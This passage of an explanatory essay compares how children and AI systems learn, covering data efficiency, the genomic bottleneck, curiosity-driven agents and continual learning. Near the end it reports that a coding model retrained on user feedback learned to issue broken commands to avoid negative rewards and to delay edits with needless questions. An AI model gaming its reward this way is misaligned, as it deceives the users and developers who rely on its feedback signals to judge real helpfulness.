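Averaging the predictions of several networks worked better still. Networks that start from different random weights learn somewhat different patterns, and the average draws on all of them. The estimated loss with unlimited networks of unlimited size was 3.17. Matching that with standard settings would take 5.17 times as much text. This figure is an extrapolation, but averaging five actual networks with 1.4 billion parameters each already gave the same benefit as having 3.75 times as much text.

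Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing language model on mathematical text. Eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly above the 39.2% for one network trained on the full 73 billion. Part of this gain came from better settings, which the network with more text did not have.

Later methods add smaller savings. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the next word both from the full text and with some earlier words hidden. Added to strong weight decay, this was worth about 1.3 times as much text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rewrite each document up to 32 times, which was worth 1.48 times as much text. Inserting explanations into the documents instead raised this to 1.80. But Llama 3.1, the model that wrote the added text, had trained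 on about 15 trillion tokens, so this experiment does not show what a learner could do with 200 million tokens alone.

The largest claimed reduction in training data is tenfold. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), Q Labs reported that a group of networks trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard network trained on a billion.

Researchers disagree about whether such savings would last with larger models and more text. In 2025, Kim and colleagues fitted trends to results from training on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and predicted that their savings would persist. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied repetition and paraphrasing in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* and found that extra computing replaced less and less of the missing text as models and datasets grew. The two results may be compatible, since the savings from averaging many networks could shrink less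 with scale than those from repeating text.

A tenfold saving is small next to a 200,000-fold gap, but it is impressive for simple methods that few people had worked on. The 2025 experiments lowered the best achievable loss on a fixed amount of text just by changing the training recipe, so a network can learn more from a given text than the Chinchilla formula implies. But nobody has yet shown that a model trained from scratch on 200 million tokens can reason about new problems as an adult can.

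### What evolution could have passed on

People often object that it is unfair to count only the words a child hears after birth. Natural selection shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a neural network starts with random weights. On this view, evolution was the child's version of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text.

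The main difficulty is that everything evolution passes on through genes has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so holds two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes in total. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, apparently counting each base pair as a byte.) The smallest version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, takes up more than ten times as much space as the genome, which also has to describe the rest of the body.

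The genome holds six billion bits, one for every 17,000 or so of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, so it cannot contain a list of the brain's connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) called this constraint the genomic bottleneck. He argued that the genome must instead encode rules for wiring the brain, and that such rules can produce useful behaviour with little or no learning.

A short genetic rule can specify a lot of wiring. The rule "connect neighbouring cells in the eye to neighbouring cells in the brain" takes few bits to write down but settles where millions of connections go. The genome's limited capacity rules out large amounts of detailed inborn content, such as the facts and phrases that a language model stores in its weights. It does not rule out an inborn expectation that objects hold together, provided a compact rule can produce it. *AI Learning Efficiency* points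 out that any inborn knowledge of language must also work for every language, since a child's genes don't determine which one it learns.

The genome also has room for a learning algorithm and for objectives, meaning whatever the brain tries to predict or finds rewarding. Patel thinks evolution mainly supplied these, while the equivalent of training a network's weights happens during a person's life. He mentions that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers the objectives more important.

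It is less clear that the brain's rule for adjusting its connections is better than a network's. Researchers have proposed many alternatives to back-propagation that a brain might use, but Gwern notes that in artificial networks they all perform about as well as back-propagation or worse. That is only indirect evidence, because the brain may use a rule nobody has thought of.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which a network gained useful biases without any data about the subject it later learned. Before training the network on language, they trained it on about 160 million tokens of artificial patterns. Each pattern was a grid of cells that changed according to a randomly chosen rule, and the network had to work out the rule to predict what came next. It then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster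 than a network without this preparation. Preparing a network with ten times as many tokens of web text helped less. Evolution may have given children a much stronger head start of this general kind, although the experiment doesn't show how.

Evolution does not count as data when we compare how many words children and machines learn from. Natural selection kept the designs of animals that had more surviving offspring, much as engineers try many networks and keep the ones that work. If we count that process toward the child's total, we should also count decades of AI research toward the machine's. Evolution can explain where a child's inductive biases come from, but the child still learns to talk from millions of words.

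This inheritance probably matters more for some abilities than for others. Experiments by Wood and his colleagues suggest that chicks need little special help from evolution to recognise an object from new angles. No comparable experiment has produced adult reasoning from the amount of language a child encounters.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety, infers from the data gap between children and machines that much better learning algorithms exist and might one day run on a single gaming computer chip. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers from the same gap that human-level AI is far away, because nobody knows how to close it. The genomic bottleneck gives some support to both views. Whatever evolution found takes up less than a gigabyte, so people could write it down, but a program that short can still be very hard to find.

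### Learning on top of earlier learning

Driving is a popular example of human sample efficiency. Patel notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla, or about 300,000 and 17 million times the teenager's practice, respectively.

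But the teenager has also spent about 88,000 waking hours learning how things move and what other people are likely to do. If those hours count, the ratio falls to about 76 for Waymo and 3,800 for Tesla. Patel says the gap is still at least three to four orders of magnitude even counting those hours, which fits Tesla's figure but not Waymo's. Neither comparison is exact. The companies don't train on every mile, Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and both need a car that is much safer than a new driver. The network must also fit on the car's computer, and a smaller network needs more data.

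Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much earlier learning helps people in a video game. Players normally assume ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous. When the researchers disguised the objects so that these assumptions no longer helped, the average time to finish the game rose from under two minutes to over twenty. A machine learner they tested on a smaller version of the game did about as well without most of these cues, because it had never relied on them.

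A comparable test for language models is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to information in its input without changing its parameters. A model can often use a new notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once. Gwern also cites an experiment in which models learned from a single grammar book to translate a language they had hardly encountered. In such cases, a trained model may need no more examples than a person does.

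This fairly compares how quickly each learns something new, but the model's earlier training was far larger than the person's. Frank observed in 2023 that in-context learning seemed to appear only in models trained on very large amounts of data. So a model may learn new things quickly but have needed a hundred thousand times more words than a person to gain that ability.

Patel doubts that models are quick learners even then. He writes that an educated person does not need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to learn. In some kinds of training, a model also attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times. The spending shows that in-context learning does not yet give companies everything they want. It is weaker evidence of how much data a new skill requires,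 because companies are paying for reliability in many unusual cases, and a few examples might be enough for ordinary competence.

In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes proposes a stricter comparison. A general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm would become a competent driver this way. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are still missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

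## Does a child learn more because it chooses its own experience?

Sam's head camera recorded many of the things he did, but a network trained on the recording cannot drop a cup to see what happens or turn round to find out what made a noise. Some researchers think this inability to act is a more basic difference between machines and children than the amount of data they get. In Smithsonian magazine's *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?* (2019), Gopnik wrote that children "don't just passively soak up data like AIs do". This was a fair description of networks that train on a fixed collection of text or video, which include all the networks trained on children's recordings. But it did not fit all AI, even in 2019. The same article describes how AlphaZero produced its own data by playing hundreds of millions of games against itself.

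### What acting could add

Acting can help a learner tell a cause from a correlation. Suppose a family closes the curtains and turns on the light every evening, and it is evening for half the time a toddler spends in the room. In recordings of this routine, the light is on whenever the curtains are closed. A network trained on them could not tell whether closing the curtains turns on the light or evening is the reason for both, even with a thousand more hours of the same routine. The toddler can find out by closing the curtains at random times. She will find the light on only half the time, so the curtains can't be what turns it on.

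The toddler doesn't have to close the curtains herself, though. A network could learn the same thing from a recording of her older sister closing them at noon, as long as the sister's reason was unrelated to the time of day. Family video contains plenty of useful actions like this, but it can't show the result of a test that nobody made.

Choosing can also make a learner more sample-efficient. Suppose a child wants to know how far a cup can stick out over the edge of a table before it falls. If she always tries the point halfway between the furthest safe position and the nearest unsafe one, seven tests will locate the tipping point to within 1% of the cup's width. Someone who watches cups land at random positions would need to see about 200 of them, on average, to locate it as precisely, because most would land too far from the tipping point to add anything new. No infant is this methodical,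 and the advantage shrinks if the results are unreliable.

Gopnik describes active learning as choosing your own data. She finds it remarkable that children spend energy on discovering that they were wrong. She thinks a child's impulsiveness is useful, even if it makes for poor planning, because acting on the world a lot produces more data. She compares childhood to a search method in computing that begins with large random jumps and gradually makes smaller ones. Children can search this wastefully because adults keep them fed and safe.

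### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the most famous experiment on active and passive learning. They raised kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, which the kittens spent in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten walked around, and its movements pulled the other along in a carrier, so both saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a solid surface just below one side and a visible drop below the other. The active kittens avoided the drop, but the passive ones did not seem to tell the two sides apart.

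A network that trains on head-camera video is in much the same position as the passive kitten. Hein and colleagues strengthened the original result in 1970 with kittens that used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The kittens later passed the tests with the first eye and failed them with the second, so a general reluctance to move cannot explain the failures.

But Richard Walk and colleagues found in 1988 that passive kittens could learn to see depth if they had something interesting to watch. Kittens that watched toy cars race round a track later distinguished the two sides of the cliff, while kittens that had the same amount of light but nothing interesting to watch did not. Perhaps the passive kittens in Held and Hein's carousel had stopped paying attention.

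Research on people followed a similar course. Held found that people wearing prisms that shifted their view adapted if they walked around but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Several other teams then failed to find this difference, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that active movement helped people adapt but was not essential. If attention explains the kitten results, they are weak evidence that machines need to choose their own experience, because a training program uses every frame of a video, however dull.

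### What infants look at and pick up

Infants choose what to attend to long before they can crawl. *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) tested whether they choose sensibly by showing 42 infants aged seven and eight months animations of a box that repeatedly revealed either a toy or nothing. The toy appeared nearly every time in some animations, hardly ever in others, and somewhere in between in the rest. Each animation ran until the infant looked away for a full second.

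The researchers used a simple statistical model to estimate how surprising each event would be to an observer who had kept count of the earlier ones. They measured surprise in bits, as in information theory. If the toy has just appeared four times in a row, the model gives a probability of 5/6 that it will appear again and 1/6 that the box will be empty. Another appearance has a surprise of 0.26 bits, and an empty box has a surprise of 2.58 bits.

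The infants were most likely to look away from events that were either very predictable or very surprising, and least likely to look away when the measure of surprise was around 1.25 bits. The effect was small. A rise of one standard deviation in the squared measure of surprise increased the chance of looking away by about 5%. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy in each, and the increase was 31%. It was 43% when the model also accounted for which toy had appeared just before.

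These results don't show that infants seek out what they can learn. A toy that appears at random half the time carries one bit of surprise at every reveal, close to the level the infants liked best, but after a while there is nothing more to learn about it. Kidd and colleagues did not test whether the infants learned more from the sequences that held their attention, and said this needed further research.

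Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, did measure learning. They showed 11-month-olds an event that was either ordinary or apparently impossible. In one version, a toy car rolled down a ramp behind a screen, towards a wall. When the screen came away, the car had either stopped at the wall or appeared to have passed through it. All the infants saw the outcome for ten seconds. An experimenter then moved the toy up and down while it seemed to make a sound, such as a squeak.

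In the test, the experimenter moved the toy and an unfamiliar one together while the sound played. Infants who had seen an impossible event looked more towards the toy that had squeaked, so they had learned which one made the sound. Infants who had seen an ordinary event showed no sign of learning this. The effect did not appear when the researchers played a sound they had not taught, or when they taught the squeak with a different toy after the impossible event, so the infants were not just excited or staring at a toy that had behaved strangely.

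In another experiment, 40 infants had a minute to play with the toy they had seen and a new one. Those who had seen an impossible event preferred the toy involved in it. They tended to bang a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float. Stahl and Feigenson see this as the infants' way of testing what had gone wrong with their expectations. Perez and Feigenson (2022) later found that infants lost interest in the surprising toy once they had seen an explanation for what it did, which makes sense if they wanted an explanation.

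The finding that surprise affects what infants do is more secure than the idea that they are testing hypotheses. Each group had only ten infants, and the result for dropping narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* suggests that a simpler process could produce similar behaviour. Surprise might make infants try a greater variety of actions, and they would gradually come to repeat the informative ones. On this account, an infant can learn a habit of banging objects without understanding why it is useful.

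The infants in the squeaking experiments learned more when surprised, even though an adult chose what to teach them and when. Surprise can therefore improve learning without any action by the child, and a training program could imitate this by updating the network more often on examples it predicts badly.

### Finding the rule behind a machine

Gopnik and her colleagues often use a blicket detector to study how children find causes. The detector is a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. It may follow a disjunctive rule, where one blicket is enough to start it, or a conjunctive rule, where two are required together. Suppose block D does nothing on its own, but D and F together start the machine. If the rule is disjunctive, F is a blicket and D isn't, but if it's conjunctive, both are.

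In 2014 Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and two colleagues showed people examples in which the machine needed two blickets, then gave them similarly ambiguous evidence about new blocks. Four-year-olds were more willing than adults to conclude that both new blocks were blickets. Adults tended to assume that one blicket was enough, despite the examples.

Language models seem to share the adults' bias. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which GX-Chen and colleagues let language-model agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions, decide which objects to put on the machine. The agents reliably worked out disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones. The same paper cites a 2026 test of smaller language models by Dhole, in which the larger models did better but were still far from revising their hypotheses flexibly. Developers have released much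 stronger models since early 2025, so these results may not describe the best current ones.

The agents' failure shows that a learner that can act must also choose informative tests and draw the right conclusions from them. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts the blicket task to study language models' confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. A model that wrongly concludes that F alone starts the machine can keep testing F with D, and the machine will light up every time. The model has to test F by itself to discover the mistake.

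Choosing seems to help people learn. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), adults who chose their own tests on a similar machine did well on conjunctive rules with relatively few tests. Choosing helped most when each choice followed closely from the results of their own earlier tests. The children's advantage in earlier experiments may therefore have arisen partly because the adults could only watch. These experiments mostly compare people who already know a great deal about machines and causes, so they provide little evidence of how much an infant gains from choosing.

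### Rewarding a machine for surprise

Engineers have tried for decades to make machines choose their own experience. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to get more reward. A game's score is an extrinsic reward, which comes from outside the agent. But an agent may have to find its way through a whole maze before it gets any extrinsic reward, and it rarely gets that far by moving at random. An intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, can lead it to explore before then.

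The simplest version of artificial curiosity uses prediction error as the intrinsic reward. The agent sees a screen, chooses an action and predicts the next screen. The larger the error in its prediction, the larger its reward. The agent also trains on what it saw, so its predictions improve, familiar places stop being rewarding, and it has to go somewhere less familiar to get more reward.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018). They gave the agents no score and did not tell them when a game ended. The agents predicted a network's summary of the next screen, because predicting every pixel worked badly. With the better of the two main types of summary, curious agents scored more points than randomly acting agents in 75% of the Atari games.

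In Breakout, for example, a player hits a ball at a wall of bricks. As the ball knocks out more bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and gives the agent more to be curious about. Losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it learned to keep playing. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers deserve some of the credit, since they arrange games so that players who make progress see interesting things happen. The designers therefore partly shaped the agents' experience, even though the agents chose their own actions.

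The method has a well-known flaw, called the noisy-television problem. Burda and colleagues put a television that the agent could control in one of their mazes. Because the agent was rewarded for seeing things it could not predict, it could keep earning rewards by changing the channel, without exploring any further. The television greatly slowed the agents' learning, although some still reached the goal after enough training.

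### Rewarding progress instead

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wrote about curious machines in the early 1990s, proposed a solution to this problem, which is to reward the agent for reducing its error. To see why this works, imagine three screens that flash either black or white every second. One is always white, and the agent already knows this. One repeats a pattern the agent can learn. The third follows the tosses of a fair coin. The agent's average error in bits might change like this as it visits each screen:

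| Number of visits | Constant screen | Patterned screen | Random screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the reward is the error itself, the patterned and random screens look equally good at first. After one visit to each, the random screen gives a reward of 1.0 and the patterned screen only 0.6, so the agent goes back to the random screen and stays there. If the reward is the fall in error, the patterned screen gives 0.4 on the first visit, then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while the other screens give nothing. Once the agent has learned the pattern, no screen gives any reward, so the agent has a reason to look elsewhere.

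In practice, the agent has only a series of individual errors, not this table of averages. Suppose a run of white flashes on the random screen has led it to give white a probability of 0.6. Its error is then 0.74 bits when the screen flashes white and 1.32 bits when it flashes black. If a white flash follows a black one, the error falls by 0.58 bits, which looks like more progress than the agent ever made on the patterned screen.

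Averaging reduces this problem but takes time. If the agent compares its average error over 100 flashes with its average over the next 100, differences due to chance will typically be about 0.04 bits. Real progress on a difficult skill could easily be smaller. Some skills also don't improve for a long time, then improve suddenly, so an agent guided by visible progress may give up on them too soon.

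*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) estimates progress with two networks. The first predicts what the agent will see next. The second learns from a record of the first network's recent errors to predict how large its error would have been in the same situation before its latest update. The reward is this predicted error minus the first network's actual error after the update. A single reward can still be misleading, but on a random screen the positive and negative rewards should roughly cancel out.

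They tested the method with a simulated car in a valley, measuring how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the agent visited. In one version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and showed random numbers. A prediction-error method like the one Burda and colleagues used covered 91% of the combinations without the extra control but only 13% with it. The progress method covered 77% without it and 67% with it. The progress method was therefore much less vulnerable to noise, but it explored less than several other methods when there was no noise. These figures are averages of five runs, which varied considerably.

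In a simulated maze where one wall flickered at random, the same method reached 1,434 of 2,176 possible positions, more than any of the methods Hou and colleagues compared it with. It also did best in four of six tests on Atari games. However, their mathematical argument assumes that the noise is the same everywhere, which is not true of a family home. A toddler also has far more possible actions than an agent in an Atari game, and some of them, such as climbing the stairs, are dangerous. No one has yet shown that an agent with this kind of curiosity can learn from scratch in a home as a child does.

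### Learning without acting

Networks trained to predict data they did not choose have already learned much of what some researchers thought required action. Networks that only watched recordings learned to judge depth and to predict what a hand will do to a toy, and networks that only read transcripts learned a good deal of grammar. So acting is not necessary for learning such things, though it might still reduce how much data a learner needs.

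The recordings contain a child's choices, because Sam decided where to go and which way to turn his head. A network trained on his video might benefit from those choices without making any itself. But Orhan and Lake's networks learned about as much from adults' head cameras as from children's. One possible reason is that a good choice depends on what the learner already knows. An infant turns towards whatever interests her at that moment, but the network may have already learned what she is looking at or not be ready to learn it, so her recorded choices would keep little of their value.

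Children with severe motor impairments are another test of how much action matters. In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak but understood English well, including complicated instructions. Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll reported in 2002 that toddlers with a form of spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that left them unable to walk, learned grammar unusually early. Children can therefore learn language without speaking it, and without walking around to explore what the words refer to.

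Movement may still make some things easier to learn. Joseph Campos and colleagues (2000) described a small group of infants with spina bifida who learned to crawl late and generally became better at finding hidden objects only after they could move around by themselves. Spina bifida can also affect the brain, so it is hard to be sure that crawling caused the improvement, but other infants show similar changes around the time they begin to crawl.

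All of these children had some control over their experience. A child who cannot walk can usually still look towards a voice, ignore a boring toy or cry until someone brings a better one. These cases are good evidence that a child can acquire concepts and language without walking or speaking, but they can't show what would happen to a child who had no control over its experience. Engineers can also combine the two ways of learning, and Dupoux and colleagues have proposed a controller that would switch a machine between observing and acting.

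## Can a deployed machine go on learning from whatever happens to it?

Developers normally freeze a network's weights before they release it. A household robot that keeps spilling soup will have the same weights next year unless its makers retrain it. In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues wrote that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially nothing". Their case that children and machines differ in kind is the strongest recent one, and it centres on this point.

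They see training before release as learning that people do for the machine. Engineers collect and filter the data, choose what the network should predict and decide when each stage ends. A language model, for example, first learns to predict text and later goes through reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its answers. It switches between these ways of learning once, when its developers decide. A toddler with a new toy may bang it, watch another child use it, follow a parent's instructions or imagine what it could do, and she switches between these by herself.

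Dupoux and colleagues think this helps explain why AI systems often struggle outside the laboratory. Real life keeps changing and always contains rare events that the training data missed, so a bigger training set can't fully solve the problem.

### A machine that would run its own training

One proposal is a machine with two learning systems. System A learns by observation, as the self-supervised networks trained on children's video do. It can find structure in huge amounts of data, but it cannot choose what to look at next and has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B learns by action, as in reinforcement learning. It can discover solutions nobody has shown it, but it usually needs a great many attempts, and someone has to define the reward.

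The two systems could help each other. Suppose a robot is learning to pour water from a jug. After watching people pour, System A could predict that tipping the jug quickly will cause a spill, so System B would not have to try every speed. System A's prediction errors could also serve as a curiosity reward. System B could tilt the jug in ways that give System A new data to learn from.

To copy a person, a robot has to switch repeatedly between watching and trying. It sees the person's arm move and has to work out how to move its own, differently shaped arm to achieve the same thing. Roboticists usually avoid this problem by having a person steer the robot's arms by remote control.

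A controller, System M, would determine when the robot watches, when it acts, what it learns from and what it stores in memory. It would receive a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty and energy level, and open or close connections between the other parts, without processing pictures or movements itself. If System A had stopped getting better at predicting the jug, System M might activate System B to try pouring. At night it could disconnect the camera and motors and train both systems on stored episodes, much as animals' brains replay recent experience during sleep.

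System M's rules would stay fixed for the machine's whole life. Dupoux and colleagues admit this may seem extreme, because people learn new ways of learning at school. But they point out that many signals that guide animal learning are simple. An infant's preference for faces, for example, amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background, a rule that would take up very little of the genome.

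To find good rules, Dupoux and colleagues suggest an outer loop modelled on evolution. A program would build a machine from a set of numbers that act as its genes, let it learn throughout a simulated life, and score it at the end. The program would then adjust the numbers and start again. People would design only the simulated worlds and the score. But each life produces only one score, and they expect the search to need millions of lives. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time would take 4,000 years to simulate a million four-year childhoods, so many simulators would have to run in parallel.

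Nobody has built this machine. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and think fully autonomous machines that can learn a broad range of things are probably decades away.

Their account of who does the work in present AI is convincing, but it doesn't show a difference in kind. In their own design, people would still choose the worlds and the score, and a fixed program would take over the selecting and scheduling. Developers already automate parts of that work, for instance by using a classifier to filter web text. If automating the rest would make a machine an autonomous learner, the difference is partly a matter of engineering. The harder question is whether a network can keep learning from a live stream of data at all.

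### How new learning damages old learning

Because everyday experience comes in long runs of similar scenes, a network that updated its weights throughout a meal would keep changing them in much the same direction. It would adapt to the meal but get worse at other tasks that depend on the same weights.

A network with only two weights can show the problem. Suppose it predicts whether a dropped cup will break, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its prediction is the first weight, plus the second weight if the cup is shiny. At the grandparents' house, every cup is shiny china and breaks when dropped. Both weights start at zero and receive the same adjustments, so each ends up at 0.5 and the network correctly predicts 1 for china.

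Back home, every cup is dull plastic and survives. The network predicts 0.5 when the correct answer is 0. Only the first weight affects this prediction, so training lowers that weight to 0. The network now predicts correctly for plastic, but its prediction for china has dropped to 0.5, although nothing about china has changed. Training on a mixture of both kinds of cup would have produced weights of 0 and 1, which give the right answer for both.

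Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small networks in 1989, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it still affects large language models. The article contrasts these models with the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in groups of nerve cells that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes more gradually. A typical network has no equivalent of the hippocampus and stores everything in the same weights.

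A learner also has to give up beliefs that are no longer true. If the family moves the cups to another cupboard, remembering the old place doesn't help anyone find them. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that training a system thoroughly and then freezing it only delays this problem. They note that many deployed systems still receive feedback they could learn from. A coding assistant, for example, can record whether programmers accept its suggestions.

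### How networks lose the ability to learn

Even a network that doesn't need to remember earlier tasks can have trouble learning new ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks thousands of small tasks, one after another. Each task was to distinguish two categories of ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses. The network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times, then took a test on 200 new ones. It then moved on to another pair of categories, keeping nearly all its weights.

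The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, networks trained in the standard way did only slightly better than a simple linear network, or worse. The tasks did not get harder on average, so the scores fell because the networks had lost plasticity, the ability to learn something new.

In another experiment, a program learned to make a simulated ant-like robot walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The floor and the robot had stayed the same, but in reinforcement learning the learner's own behaviour affects the data it gets, so its experience can keep changing.

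Dohare and colleagues found that many of the networks' units, the small calculating elements that the weights connect, had become dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every example, small changes to the unit's weights make no difference, so back-propagation doesn't adjust them and the unit keeps outputting zero. Other units had become too similar to one another to add much.

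These results are strong evidence of a flaw in standard training, but they don't show how quickly it would affect a large language model. Dohare and colleagues did not have enough computing power to test one, because a systematic study takes thousands of times as much computing as training a single network. In a test on handwritten digits that needed less computing, small networks lost the most ability to learn, though the largest also lost some. They also say that this loss may not occur when a network learns only a small number of tasks.

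### Remedies and what they cost

Replay reduces forgetting by mixing stored examples with new ones. In the example of the cups, adding some china cups to the weeks of plastic ones would lead the network to the correct weights. The Zero-shot World Model's training in order of age relied on a limited form of replay, shuffling a child's video within windows of up to a day.

This approach requires storing past data and continuing to train on it. A home robot that stored everything it saw would build up an enormous and very private record of family life. Factories face a similar problem with sensor data. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied maintenance at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years and keeping all the data was often impractical. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared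 with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on new data. The task was narrow and engineers had chosen the sensors, but the data came from a real factory that kept changing.

Selective updating protects the weights that matter most for old skills. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes a well-known version from 2017, elastic weight consolidation, which slows changes to those weights. But this also makes new learning harder. In the example of the cups, suppose training minimises the squared error on plastic plus the squared change in each weight. The first weight then stops at 0.25 instead of 0, and the network predicts 0.75 for china and 0.25 for plastic, so it forgets less about china but also learns less about plastic. Developers can avoid this conflict by adding new parts for new skills, but then the network keeps growing and they need a way to detect when a new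 skill begins.

Resetting some of a network's units can restore its plasticity, or ability to keep learning. In Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, a program estimates each unit's usefulness by multiplying the size of its output by the combined size of its outgoing weights. It occasionally gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't immediately disturb the network. In one experiment, the program did this about once every 200 updates in the final layer, which was enough to prevent the loss of plasticity. Weight decay also helped in many cases.

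The program measures a unit's usefulness with a running average that keeps 99% of its previous value at each update. After 500 updates, the unit's earlier usefulness counts for less than 1% of the average. A unit needed only to recognize Christmas decorations could therefore be rated useless by July. Dohare and colleagues did not test for this kind of forgetting, because their networks either kept training on old categories or never had to return to them. Richard Sutton, one of the researchers, nevertheless calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build machines that learn continually. The 2024 experiments support his optimism about plasticity, but they do not yet support his claim about forgetting.

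No single method works for every kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on an open language model with 8 billion parameters. In one test, the model trained on software tool use, then finance, then biology. One method retrained the weights while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers. With this method, the model finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

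The same method did badly when facts changed. The researchers took changed facts from monthly copies of Wikipedia and also tested facts that had stayed the same, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the right one. After three rounds of updates, the model's score on the unchanged facts had fallen from about 0.30 to 0.15. A form of reinforcement learning improved the score on the changed facts without a similar loss on the others. But it got worse at predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward is mostly noise. Larger models might behave differently, but the results suggest that a machine in a changing home would need several ways of updating itself and a way to choose between them, which gives some support to the idea of a System M.

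### Systems that already learn from use

Some companies now retrain models on data from their use after release. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trains its coding model on users' interactions with it and can produce a new version every five hours. A summary on daily.dev reports that after this training, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The startup Trajectory sells a similar service to other companies, according to Inc. Russia.

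So "essentially nothing" is too strong for a product like Cursor's, if its repeated retraining counts as part of the system. But the company, not the model, determined what the model should learn by choosing which reactions count as good or bad. The model learned to exploit those choices. According to daily.dev, it learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

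Training can also happen while a machine works on a task. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model that adjusts while it plans, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. LeCun also worked on that model. In their March paper, Dupoux and colleagues dismissed methods of this general kind as "minor variations" on a rigid system, because a child learns an entire language after "deployment".

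Developers also have reasons to keep weights fixed even when they could update them. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says people trust a model partly because they expect it to work today if it worked yesterday, but a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. Dupoux and colleagues warn that a machine free to explore would be harder to keep to its intended goals. So the fact that most deployed models don't learn is weak evidence that they can't.

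Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. Transformer reports that Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks it may be easier than it looks. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The comparison of eight methods, published in July 2026, found useful partial solutions but no general one.

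### Learning from notes while the weights stay fixed

One could reply to Dupoux and colleagues that a machine can learn in context, without changing its weights. If it can also write notes to a file and read them later, what it learns can outlast a single conversation. A robot that reads "the blue jug drips, so pour slowly" before each meal may spill less soup, even though its weights are the same. If learning means getting better through experience, this should count as learning.

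*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this with 97 tasks and a fixed language model, Mistral Large. Without a memory, the model succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. A memory built from experience raised this to 10.3%, and one built from instruction raised it to 17.0%. But neither kind of memory increased the share of tasks the model completed in all four attempts, which stayed at 3.1%.

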